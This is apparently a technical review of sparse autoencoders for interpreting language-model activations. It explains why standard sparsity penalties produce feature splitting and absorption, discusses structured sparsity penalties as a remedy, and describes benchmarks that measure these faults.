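# Structured sparsity penalties for learning faithful features from model activations

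## Sparse dictionaries of model activations and how their features go wrong

A structured sparsity penalty is a term in a training objective that penalizes some combinations of active variables less than others. Researchers in statistics and signal processing developed such penalties mainly between 2006 and the early 2010s. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, have since adopted them as a possible remedy for two faults in the sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for breaking a network's internal state into readable parts. The faults are that a single concept can be split across several parts, and that a part which appears to represent a concept does not activate for some instances of it.

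### Activations as sparse sums

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Vision models have a similar list for each patch of an image. Researchers most often study the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to.

Interpreting an activation vector one entry at a time mostly fails. In the small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as only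 a few concepts are present at once. However, superposition remains a hypothesis. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for every concept, and that some concepts do not correspond to a single direction.

If the hypothesis is roughly right, an activation $x$ is approximately a weighted sum:

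$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset, each $d_i$ is a direction, and $z_i$ measures how strongly that direction is present. The set of directions is called a dictionary, each direction an atom, and each coefficient $z_i$ a latent. For any one input, almost all latents are zero. The nonzero latents form the support, which changes from token to token.

A dictionary usually has many more atoms than the activation has entries, so infinitely many combinations of atoms reproduce the same activation exactly, and a rule is needed to choose among them. One such rule is to pick the sparsest combination, meaning the one with the fewest atoms. This idea predates its use on language models. Barez and colleagues recount that neuroscientists in the 1990s decomposed natural images this way and found components that resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

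### The sparse autoencoder

Classical dictionary learning solves a fresh optimisation problem to find the code for each input, which is too slow for billions of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that search with a single layer that estimates the code in one pass. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

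The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, and the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the atoms. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the following loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the $\ell_1$ norm of the code (the sum of the absolute values of its latents) multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a high $\lambda$ pushes more latents to zero and loses information, while a low $\lambda$ improves reconstruction but makes the code denser and less readable.

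Ideally the penalty would count the active latents (the $\ell_0$ norm). But small changes to the weights usually leave this count unchanged, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly, and the $\ell_1$ norm is used instead. The $\ell_1$ penalty can shrink without any latent becoming inactive, because halving every latent and doubling the length of every atom halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues use atoms of unit length, while *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each latent by the length of its atom before applying the penalty.

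Neither fix cures shrinkage. The $\ell_1$ norm charges for the size of a latent as well as for its presence, so latents come out smaller than they should. Three alternatives avoid this:

- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled up in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $n \times k$ largest latents across a batch of $n$ inputs, so that some inputs can use more than others, and switches to one fixed threshold after training.
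- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold below which it is zero and penalises the count of active latents directly, using approximate gradients to get round the flatness.

TopK and BatchTopK use hard selection, which chooses the active latents by a rule and adds no penalty to the loss. An $\ell_1$ penalty grows with the size of each latent, JumpReLU's penalty adds $\lambda$ for each active latent, and TopK gives each active latent one of $k$ places. In all three, the amount a latent adds to the penalty, or the number of places it takes up, does not depend on which other latents are active.

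These methods scale to commercial language models. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many of the latents were interpretable. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in images as well as text, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. However, about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% were dead.

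### Splitting and absorption

A latent can look convincing on the examples that activate it most strongly and still match its concept poorly. Bricken and colleagues saw this when they trained dictionaries of increasing size on the same activations. With 512 atoms, one latent covered base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 atoms there were three, of which one responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 atoms there were many more. This is called feature splitting, where one concept is spread over several atoms that each cover part of it. In the standard example, from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), a small dictionary has a "mathematics" latent, and a larger one has "algebra" and "geometry" latents instead.

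Splitting is not always a defect. Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with separate latents for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". Both were easy to identify, and the finer distinction is more useful for some purposes. Splitting is a bigger problem when it leaves no latent for the general concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. The network may actually use punctuation in general.

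Absorption concerns concepts that form a hierarchy. A child feature occurs only when its parent feature does. For example, "golden retriever" is a child of "dog" because every golden retriever is a dog (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *SynthSAEBench*). Similarly, "the token is 'short'" is a child of "the token starts with S".

Chanin and colleagues examined that last pair in a published dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One latent looked like a detector for tokens that start with S. It scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines precision (how many of its firings are correct) with recall (how many of the true cases it catches). In a test prompt full of S-words, it fired on all of them except "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's atom contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main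 latent's by cosine similarity. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly on that token, so it contributed roughly the usual amount of that direction. Switching it off had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from its atom.

So the information was still in the code, but in a different latent. This is called feature absorption, where a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent has taken over its direction there. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss when features form a hierarchy, and they found it in all of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested, across a range of sizes and sparsity levels. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*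 (2023) describes an earlier sign of it, a latent that fired only on apostrophes, but not on all of them.

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. When a concept splits, one can usually describe which inputs each piece covers. An absorbed latent seems to keep its meaning but fails to fire on some inputs that nobody would guess. Researchers normally interpret a latent by looking at the inputs on which it fires, so they don't see these misses.

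### Why a silent gap matters

Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring a network for a particular feature as one use of a good decomposition, and others have since built detectors on SAE latents. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes classifiers that read the latents of a TopK autoencoder for a version of GPT-4o. For classification, the paper replaces the TopK rule with thresholds, because under TopK whether a latent stays active depends on the size of all the others. In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), a linear classifier uses summaries of each latent over a response, such as how often it fires and its peak value, to recognise material that the model is supposed to forget. Both approaches are attractive because each weight in a linear classifier can be traced to a latent that a person can inspect.

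*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on seven of the ten cases of its concept, a recall of 70%, while other latents cover the remaining three. Under absorption, the misses fall consistently on a particular subtype. If they were random, the user could probably catch most of them by averaging over neighbouring tokens. The latent's value on the missed subtype is also zero, so lowering the cut-off recovers nothing. A deception latent that does not fire on one kind of deception would therefore pass any validation test that lacked that kind. Chanin and colleagues say such gaps should worry users most when the concept is deceptive behaviour or bias.

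A classifier that uses many latents can close the gap by giving weight to the child as well as the parent, but only for subtypes that appear in its labelled training examples. Where such examples exist, a linear probe (a simple classifier on the activation itself) may be enough without a dictionary, and in the first-letter tests of Chanin and colleagues no SAE latent matched one. The case for an unsupervised dictionary is strongest when the user cannot list the subtypes in advance, which is also when an unknown gap does the most damage.

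### What "faithful" means

The literature uses "faithful" in more than one sense. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call a decomposition faithful when the reconstruction is close to the original activation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, uses "mechanistic faithfulness" for explanations that identify computations the model really performs. Splitting and absorption require a separate standard, under which a dictionary is faithful to a concept if one unit stands for that concept and fires wherever the concept is present. Splitting violates this standard by dividing the concept among several units, while absorption leaves the unit silent on some inputs that contain the concept. The unit is normally a single atom, but it may be a block of atoms if the concept needs more than one dimension.

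Low reconstruction error guarantees none of this. In the "short" example, two separate latents or one latent with a merged atom can produce exactly the same vector. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading atoms densely through the space, but it would reveal no structure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, many of them in hierarchies. The kind whose latents best matched the true features reconstructed poorly. Another kind, which picks its latents one after another, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between directions without learning the true features.

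The standard is hard to apply outside synthetic data because nobody has a list of the concepts a network uses. Researchers can check a feature for a word's first letter against the spelling, but they have no comparable way to check a feature for deception. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether their features capture the model's computations. Barez and colleagues add that when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. That is a reason to be cautious about treating a dictionary, structured or not, as an inventory of what is in the network.

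### Charging for patterns

A structured sparsity penalty depends on which latents are active together, as well as on how many are active and how large they are. It can heavily penalize a code that activates "golden retriever" without "dog", or add a single fixed penalty for using a block of atoms, however many of its members a given input uses. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes this as sparsity with a prior over which supports are admissible. It traces the idea to the group lasso, which Yuan and Lin published in 2006 and which keeps or drops variables in groups, and to Eldar and Bölcskei's 2009 work on block-sparse signals. Jenatton, Mairal, Bach and others developed penalties for trees and overlapping groups from about 2010.

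The older work does not settle whether penalizing patterns of active latents would keep a parent latent active when its child is active, and keep a concept in one unit, without making reconstruction unacceptably worse. Much of that work assumed that the analyst already knew the groups, and often the dictionary as well, whereas an autoencoder has to learn its atoms from the model's activations and somebody has to decide how to group them. Most recent systems also replace the norms with selection rules that either keep a fixed number of blocks or let a child latent fire only if its parent does, and a theorem about a norm need not hold for such a rule. Of the three block-based designs that Fel and colleagues tested, only one uses the group lasso penalty. Researchers therefore have to measure whether any of these designs reduces splitting or absorption in trained dictionaries.

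## Why charging for features one at a time rewards absorption and splitting

Ordinary sparsity penalties add a separate term for each active latent. If two concepts occur together in part of the data, a dictionary can lower the total penalty by storing both in one atom.

### A parent, a child and two dictionaries

Let the orthogonal unit vectors $p$ and $c$ be the directions of a parent feature and its child. Each input is either $p$ (say, a token that starts with S) or $p+c$ (the token "short"). The faithful dictionary has the atoms $p$ and $c$. The absorbed dictionary has the atoms $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the second atom unit length.

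| Dictionary | Code for $p$ | Code for $p+c$ | $\ell_1$ cost of $p+c$ | Active latents for $p+c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: $p$, $c$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Absorbed: $p$, $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ | (1, 0) | (0, $\sqrt{2}$) | 1.41 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs exactly, so only sparsity distinguishes them. On $p+c$, the absorbed dictionary, whose parent latent is inactive on "short", has a 29% lower $\ell_1$ penalty and half the JumpReLU penalty. TopK with one latent per input also favours absorption, because the faithful dictionary would have to drop either $p$ or $c$, leaving a squared error of 1.

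The saving does not depend on these particular numbers. When atoms have unit length, the latents in an exact code add up to at least the length of the input, by the triangle inequality. The total equals that length only when the input lies along a single atom. Since $p+c$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, the absorbed dictionary gives it the lowest possible $\ell_1$ penalty. An $\ell_1$ penalty is therefore smallest when every input has its own atom, whether or not that atom stands for a concept.

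*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a more general condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy under an $\ell_1$ penalty, with no assumptions about how the data arose. It implies that no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another latent is. In the faithful dictionary, the child's latent is active only when the parent's is. The condition compares the angle between two atoms with the range of values that one latent takes while the other is off. Since the child's latent is zero whenever the parent's is off, the condition can hold only if their atoms point the same way, so the faithful dictionary is not even a local optimum. Independent features satisfy the condition because each one covers its full range while the other is off. The derivation assumes an encoder that finds the best code for every input, which the single-layer encoder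 of an ordinary SAE only approximates.

### Absorption by degrees

The proof by Chanin and colleagues covers the whole path between no absorption and full absorption. A number $\delta$ runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full) and sets the weights of the two latents:

$$e_1 = p - \delta c, \quad e_2 = c, \qquad d_1 = p, \quad d_2 = c + \delta p$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the encoder's directions and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the atoms. The input $p$ gives the code $(1, 0)$ whatever the value of $\delta$. For $p+c$, the first latent is $(p-\delta c)\cdot(p+c) = 1-\delta$ and the second is 1. The reconstruction is then $(1-\delta)p + (c+\delta p) = p+c$, which is exact for every $\delta$. If a share $P_{11}$ of inputs contains both features and a share $P_{10}$ contains the parent alone, the average $\ell_1$ cost is

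$$P_{11}(2-\delta) + P_{10}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, provided the child ever occurs. Gradient descent on this family of weights will therefore increase $\delta$ until the parent latent no longer activates on inputs where the child occurs.

The proof overstates the saving. Its second atom has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which lets the penalty on $p+c$ fall from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. If every atom has unit length, the penalty is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41, so the conclusion stands. More seriously, the proof compares only dictionaries of this one form, so it shows that absorption lowers the loss but not that training has to end there.

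Methods that count active latents also reward absorption. For any $\delta$ below 1, both latents fire on $p+c$, so the count stays at 2 and falls to 1 only when absorption is complete. Under TopK, the reconstruction error also rewards partial absorption. If only the second latent may fire on $p+c$, the reconstruction misses $(1-\delta)p$, and the squared error $(1-\delta)^2$ shrinks as $\delta$ grows.

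Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in toy models. They placed four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and trained an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), with its overall frequency unchanged, the parent's latent stopped firing on inputs containing the child, and the child's atom became a mixture of the two. The autoencoder still recovered the other two features, which remained independent. A separate test with BatchTopK, twelve features and no $\ell_1$ penalty also produced clear absorption.

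Real concepts vary in strength and seldom form perfect hierarchies. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary slightly, the parent's latent no longer switched off every time the child was present. It fired at 0.22 on a typical input with both features, compared with 1.00 on the parent alone, and switched off entirely only when the parent was weaker than usual. They call this partial absorption. A merged atom fixes the ratio between parent and child, so the autoencoder uses the parent's latent as a small correction. The code's total $\ell_1$ penalty was 1.49, still well below 2. In another variant, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present, a smaller distortion. A detection threshold set at half the normal value, for example, would miss the parent in the first case and detect it in the second.

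### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ. The encoder direction $p-c$ keeps the parent's latent at zero on the child's inputs, while the parent's decoder atom remains $p$. This is impossible if the encoder and decoder share weights, because the absorbed dictionary would then code $p+c$ as $(1, \sqrt{2})$ and reconstruct it as $2p+c$, which counts the parent twice.

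In toy models, an autoencoder with tied weights recovers both the parent and the child, even when ten features share nine dimensions and their directions have to overlap. But tying the weights removes the saving that made absorption attractive. Every input with both features again incurs a penalty of 2 instead of 1.41 and uses two latents instead of one. Under a fixed TopK budget, the additional latent takes a place that another concept could have used. In the ten-feature case, the reconstruction error also no longer reached zero. These experiments show that the asymmetry between encoder and decoder is necessary for this kind of absorption, but they did not include a language model, so they do not show that tying the weights is a practical cure.

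### Concepts that fill more than one dimension

Hierarchies also cause splitting. A dictionary with latents for both "base64" and "digits in base64" would violate Dorrell's condition, because the narrower latent would be active only when the broader one was. This explains why wider dictionaries replaced the general base64 latent with several specific ones. The split is therefore weak evidence about whether the network itself represents the general concept.

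A concept can also split because it needs more than one direction, as the months of the year do. In Mistral-7B, an open language model, activations at month names form a ring in calendar order, and moving an activation around the ring changes the model's predictions about dates. Two perpendicular directions span the plane of the ring (three atoms are enough if latents cannot be negative). But Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, selected 77 latents in an existing SAE for their responses to month names, and the 12 that contributed most to representing months supplied only 28% of the set's activation.

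They offer two explanations. One is geometric. Suppose that a concept fills part of a $d$-dimensional subspace, that its inputs have length $t$, and that the autoencoder may use at most $k$ atoms for each input. If it must reconstruct every input to within an error $\varepsilon$, and $k$ is smaller than $d$, the number of atoms $N$ satisfies

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

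The constant $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and how much of the subspace the inputs fill. The exponent comes from comparing volumes. Any $k$ atoms span a $k$-dimensional slice, and only a fraction of roughly $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$ of the inputs lies within $\varepsilon$ of it. There are at most about $N^k$ such slices, so $N^k(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$ cannot be too small if they are to cover the inputs. Taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

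If only one atom may be active at a time and latents may be negative, each atom covers a short arc of the circle and the arc opposite it. Covering the full circle takes 16 atoms for an error of 10% of the radius and 158 for an error of 1%. In higher dimensions, the number of atoms grows much faster as the allowed error shrinks. With $d=6$ and a 10% error, the factor multiplying $C$ is 100,000 for one active atom, 100 for two and 10 for three. If six atoms may be active at once, six are enough to reduce the error to zero.

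It is less clear how far this bound explains real dictionaries. It assumes that inputs fill a continuous patch of the subspace, whereas twelve fixed points would need no more than twelve atoms. It also applies only when the budget is smaller than the dimension of the concept. Most SAEs allow dozens of active latents per token, so an autoencoder could easily use two or three for the month. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to inputs that contain several concepts and some noise, but $k$ is then the budget for the whole input and must still be smaller than the dimension of a single concept.

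The bound is more relevant when many concepts must share a small number of active latents. On synthetic data, Dalili and Mahdavi counted the TopK atoms that supplied 90% of a feature's reconstruction, measured by squared length. For 16-dimensional features, reducing the number of active latents from 64 to 32 raised the count from about 32 atoms to 647 and made reconstruction worse. For four-dimensional features, the count stayed near 8.

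### Why extra atoms lower the $\ell_1$ loss

The other explanation does not depend on a tight budget, and it is a better fit for the months. Dalili and Mahdavi start from a dictionary that already has $d$ perpendicular atoms spanning the concept's subspace, and they ask whether one more atom inside the same subspace can lower the loss. The new atom adds nothing to what the dictionary can represent. They find that it lowers the loss anyway, for the following reason:

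1. The $\ell_1$ penalty shrinks every active latent by $\lambda$, so the best code leaves a small residual of size $\lambda$ along each of the $d$ atoms.
2. A new unit atom that points midway between the others lines up with all of these residuals at once. For inputs with only positive coordinates, its overlap with the total residual is $\lambda\sqrt{d}$.
3. An atom stays unused only if this overlap is at most $\lambda$. Since $\lambda\sqrt{d}$ is larger than $\lambda$ whenever $d$ is at least 2, using the new atom a little reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

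The same holds for any direction in the subspace other than the original atoms and their opposites. If $s$ is the sum of the absolute coordinates of the new atom, the average loss falls by at least $\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}(s-1)^2$ times the probability that an input's coordinates all exceed $\lambda$ in magnitude and match the new atom's signs. The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be smaller than $t/\sqrt{d}$.

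On the circle, exact reconstruction with two perpendicular atoms has an average $\ell_1$ penalty of $1.27t$. Adding the two diagonals lowers this to $1.05t$. One of these diagonals is the atom $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ from the absorbed dictionary, so the same reduction in penalty leads to both absorption and splitting. Each further atom brings the average closer to $t$, which it reaches only when every input has its own atom. Dorrell reaches the same limit by another method, finding that the optimum for a sufficiently wide dictionary assigns an atom to each separate ray of data. Such a dictionary needs roughly half the square of the number of data points in atoms, far more than anyone would train, but the result shows that splitting does not naturally stop at the level of human concepts.

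A wide dictionary has many spare atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi show that if some of them are exact copies of the original atoms, rotating a copy by an arbitrarily small amount lowers the loss. Their theorem covers only the $\ell_1$ penalty, and it assumes ideal codes and inputs spread evenly over a sphere. They do not claim that TopK training must fragment a concept in the same way. When the penalty is just the number of active latents, an extra atom helps only on inputs that it allows to be reconstructed well enough with fewer active latents.

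### Tiling a curved concept

Experiments on trained dictionaries suggest that fragmentation is not confined to $\ell_1$ penalties. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts whose values lie along a curve or surface, called a manifold. An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed set of atoms reconstructs every point on it. The alternative is tiling, where different atoms cover different regions. In the extreme form, called shattering, the sets of active atoms in different regions barely overlap. In the intermediate form, called dilution, the sets overlap a good deal, but no small set reconstructs the whole manifold.

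They prove that an ideal sparse decoder will capture the manifold if $k$ atoms span the subspace that contains it, the cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$, and the reconstruction error is low. For a ring in a plane, the limit on similarity is 1/3. However, the theorem assumes a suitable dictionary, and the $\ell_1$ result gives a reason why training may not produce one. A diagonal atom has a similarity of 0.71 with each of its neighbours, far above the limit.

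Bhalla and colleagues first trained TopK autoencoders on synthetic mixtures of circles, spheres, Möbius strips and other shapes. The autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active latents per input. With fewer, they broke the shapes into pieces, and with more, they spread them across redundant latents. Allowing more active latents therefore does not by itself solve the problem raised by the covering bound.

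They then trained five types of SAE, including TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, on Llama 3.1 8B. For each concept, they selected atoms one at a time and measured how much of the manifold the atoms selected so far could reconstruct. Reconstruction levelled off only after they had selected many more atoms than the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which indicates dilution. On the manifold of years, many latents responded to the final digit and so fired every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the same work, shows one latent for cold weather at one end of the temperature manifold and another for extreme heat at the other.

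Each of these latents has a sensible label, and together they preserve the shape, but no single latent represents "temperature". Bhalla and colleagues also point out that many different tilings fit the same curve equally well, which may be one reason retrained autoencoders so often find different features.

### A reward or a trap?

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain absorption differently. They analyse only the reconstruction error and let the activation function, such as TopK, enforce sparsity. Their argument relies on partial minima, which are weight settings that changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot improve, although changing both together might. In their simplest example, one latent fires on two unrelated features, its atom points halfway between them, and the other latent is dead.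 The error is 1 when it could be 0, but the gradient is zero, so training can stall.

Tang and colleagues prove that such points exist for a wide class of firing patterns in which a latent responds to several features. They then show that when features form a hierarchy, the encoder can produce absorption-like patterns. For example, if one latent can respond to four breeds of dog, the encoder can also make one latent respond only to border collies and another to the remaining three breeds. Gradient descent may get stuck in that pattern.

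The two accounts imply different remedies. If absorption is a solution where training gets stuck, a better optimiser or starting point should reduce it. Tang and colleagues propose pinning some atoms to known directions. This raised a TopK autoencoder's recovery of synthetic features from 84.9% to 87.6%, although the benchmark doesn't measure absorption. If the loss rewards absorption, a better optimiser will only find it more reliably, so the loss has to change.

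The argument that the sparsity penalty rewards absorption is stronger for strict hierarchies. Both dictionaries in the two-feature example have zero reconstruction error, so neither is a poor local minimum of that error, and Dorrell's condition rules out the faithful dictionary as an optimum. The simplified loss that Tang and colleagues use keeps only inputs with a single active feature, so it has no term for an input like $p+c$, where the parent and child compete for the same latents. Their theory may still explain why some dictionaries have more gaps than the sparsity penalty alone would produce.

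### Two meanings of "absorption"

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, offer a formula for when absorption occurs, but they use the word for a different event. They consider a family of child features, such as apple, banana and pear, that share a parent direction (fruit). Each child is the parent direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$ that is specific to that child. Suppose that $k$ children are present at once and that each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss. There are two simple ways to code the input:

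- One latent per child reconstructs the input exactly and costs $\lambda k$.
- A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but loses everything specific to the children, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$.

The parent latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of children grows. With one child there is no threshold, because a single child latent incurs the same penalty as the parent latent and reconstructs the input better. In the example of "short", by contrast, absorption needs only one child and lowers the loss at any positive $\lambda$.

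The evidence for the formula is mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared the two costs directly in 30 synthetic settings and found the switch within 15% of the predicted point each time, but this mainly checks the arithmetic. In trained TopK autoencoders, the switch came within one step of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. On Pythia-160m, a small language model, their preregistered test required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but they found +0.41. They traced the failure to the effect of family size on their measure and developed another measure, which gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers on held-out families.

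The word "absorption" therefore has two uses. For Chanin and colleagues, it means that a parent's latent fails to activate on some of the parent's cases, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it the same way. In *HiPACE*, it means that the parent's atom survives and the children lose theirs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not predict the failures to activate that Chanin's group measured. They attribute those failures to the dynamics of $\ell_1$ training, although the BatchTopK toy model produced them without an $\ell_1$ penalty.

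This difference affects how to read claims about new designs. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries so that its first few atoms have to reconstruct the input on their own. Other researchers have reported that this reduces absorption, meaning that parent latents stay active more often. Zhang and colleagues predict that the same design lowers the threshold at which the penalty on child-specific latents outweighs their benefit, from $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$ to $\alpha^2$. Both claims can be true, since a design that keeps parent latents active may lose child latents as a result.

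## How splitting and absorption are measured

Reconstruction error cannot reveal absorption, so detecting it requires a concept whose true cases researchers can list. Chanin and colleagues chose spelling because the right answer is easy to check and a simple prompt shows whether the model can produce it.

### The first-letter test

For the letter S, the test works as follows:

1. Prompt the model with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and record the activation at the word itself. On 80% of the words, train a linear probe to separate those that start with S from the rest. Keep the other 20% for testing.
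2. Find the latents that track the letter. Train another probe on the latents, with an $\ell_1$ penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights. These are the main latents, and often there is only one.
3. Collect the S-words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is zero.
4. For each of these words, estimate how far the model's preference for the right letter would fall if a given latent were zero. (Setting a latent to zero is an ablation.) The preference is the output score of the right letter minus the average score of the wrong ones.
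5. Record an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction, and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of S-words that the probe classifies correctly. The latent for "short" has a similarity of 0.12, well above the first threshold.

Chanin and colleagues expect this strict test to underestimate absorption. It misses cases where several latents share the parent's direction or where the parent's latent fires weakly instead of not at all. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. By then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating a latent at the word has little effect.

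### From ablation to projection

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations, replaced ablation with a measurement that works at any layer. Let $q$ be the unit vector along the probe's direction. A latent contributes $z_i\,(d_i \cdot q)$ to the letter, which is its value multiplied by the overlap between its atom and the probe. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ the total contribution of other latents that point the same way. If $M$ falls short of the activation's own projection $x \cdot q$, the score for that word is

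$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

All other words score zero. Mean absorption is the average over every word that the probe classifies correctly.

This score registers partial absorption. Chanin and colleagues' proof uses a family of toy dictionaries in which $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). If the probe finds the parent's direction, the score on an input with both features is exactly $\delta$. Full absorption is a stricter measure. Dalili and Mahdavi count a word only if every main latent is below $10^{-8}$ and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's projection. In the toy dictionaries, this measure stays at zero until $\delta$ reaches 1.

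Mean absorption and full absorption can rank the same autoencoders in opposite orders. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, report both measures for a compressed version of Gemma 2 2B. A published autoencoder with about 82 active latents per token had a mean absorption of 0.106 and a full absorption of 0.102. One that they trained had about 4,700 active latents per token, a mean absorption of 0.355 and a full absorption of 0.001. This is probably because a main latent in such a dense code is almost always active, which keeps full absorption low, while thousands of small overlaps with the probe add up and raise the mean. Readers also need to check the direction of a chart's scale, because Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus the score so that higher is better.

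Without ablation, a projection shows that a latent carries the letter's direction, but not that the model uses that latent to spell.

### Counting the pieces

The same procedure measures splitting. The tester starts with the best single latent and adds others one at a time, as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The splitting score is the number of latents kept. "L" has separate lowercase and uppercase latents, so adding the second clearly raises F1 and the score is 2. For "N", a second latent hardly changes F1, so the score is 1.

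The 0.03 threshold also determines whether a gap counts as splitting or absorption. Suppose the parent's latent has no false positives but misses a share $m$ of the parent's cases, and the missed cases all belong to one child. Its F1 is $2(1-m)/(2-m)$. Adding the child's latent raises this to 1, a gain of $m/(2-m)$, which exceeds 0.03 when $m$ is above about 6%. The child's latent then counts as a main latent, and the absorption score falls to zero. "Short" is one of very many S-words, so its gap counts as absorption. If the children were the four seasons, each about equally common, the same kind of gap would count as splitting.

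A concept spread over dozens of latents gets a splitting score of 1 if each latent adds less than 0.03. SAEBench also caps the count at ten.

### Atoms that resemble each other

Composition is a related fault, in which one atom stores a combination such as "red triangle" instead of leaving "red" and "triangle" to separate atoms. The measure needs only the decoder. For each atom, it takes the cosine similarity to the most similar other atom, and it averages these over the dictionary of $N$ atoms:

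$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_{j \ne i}\; d_i \cdot d_j$$

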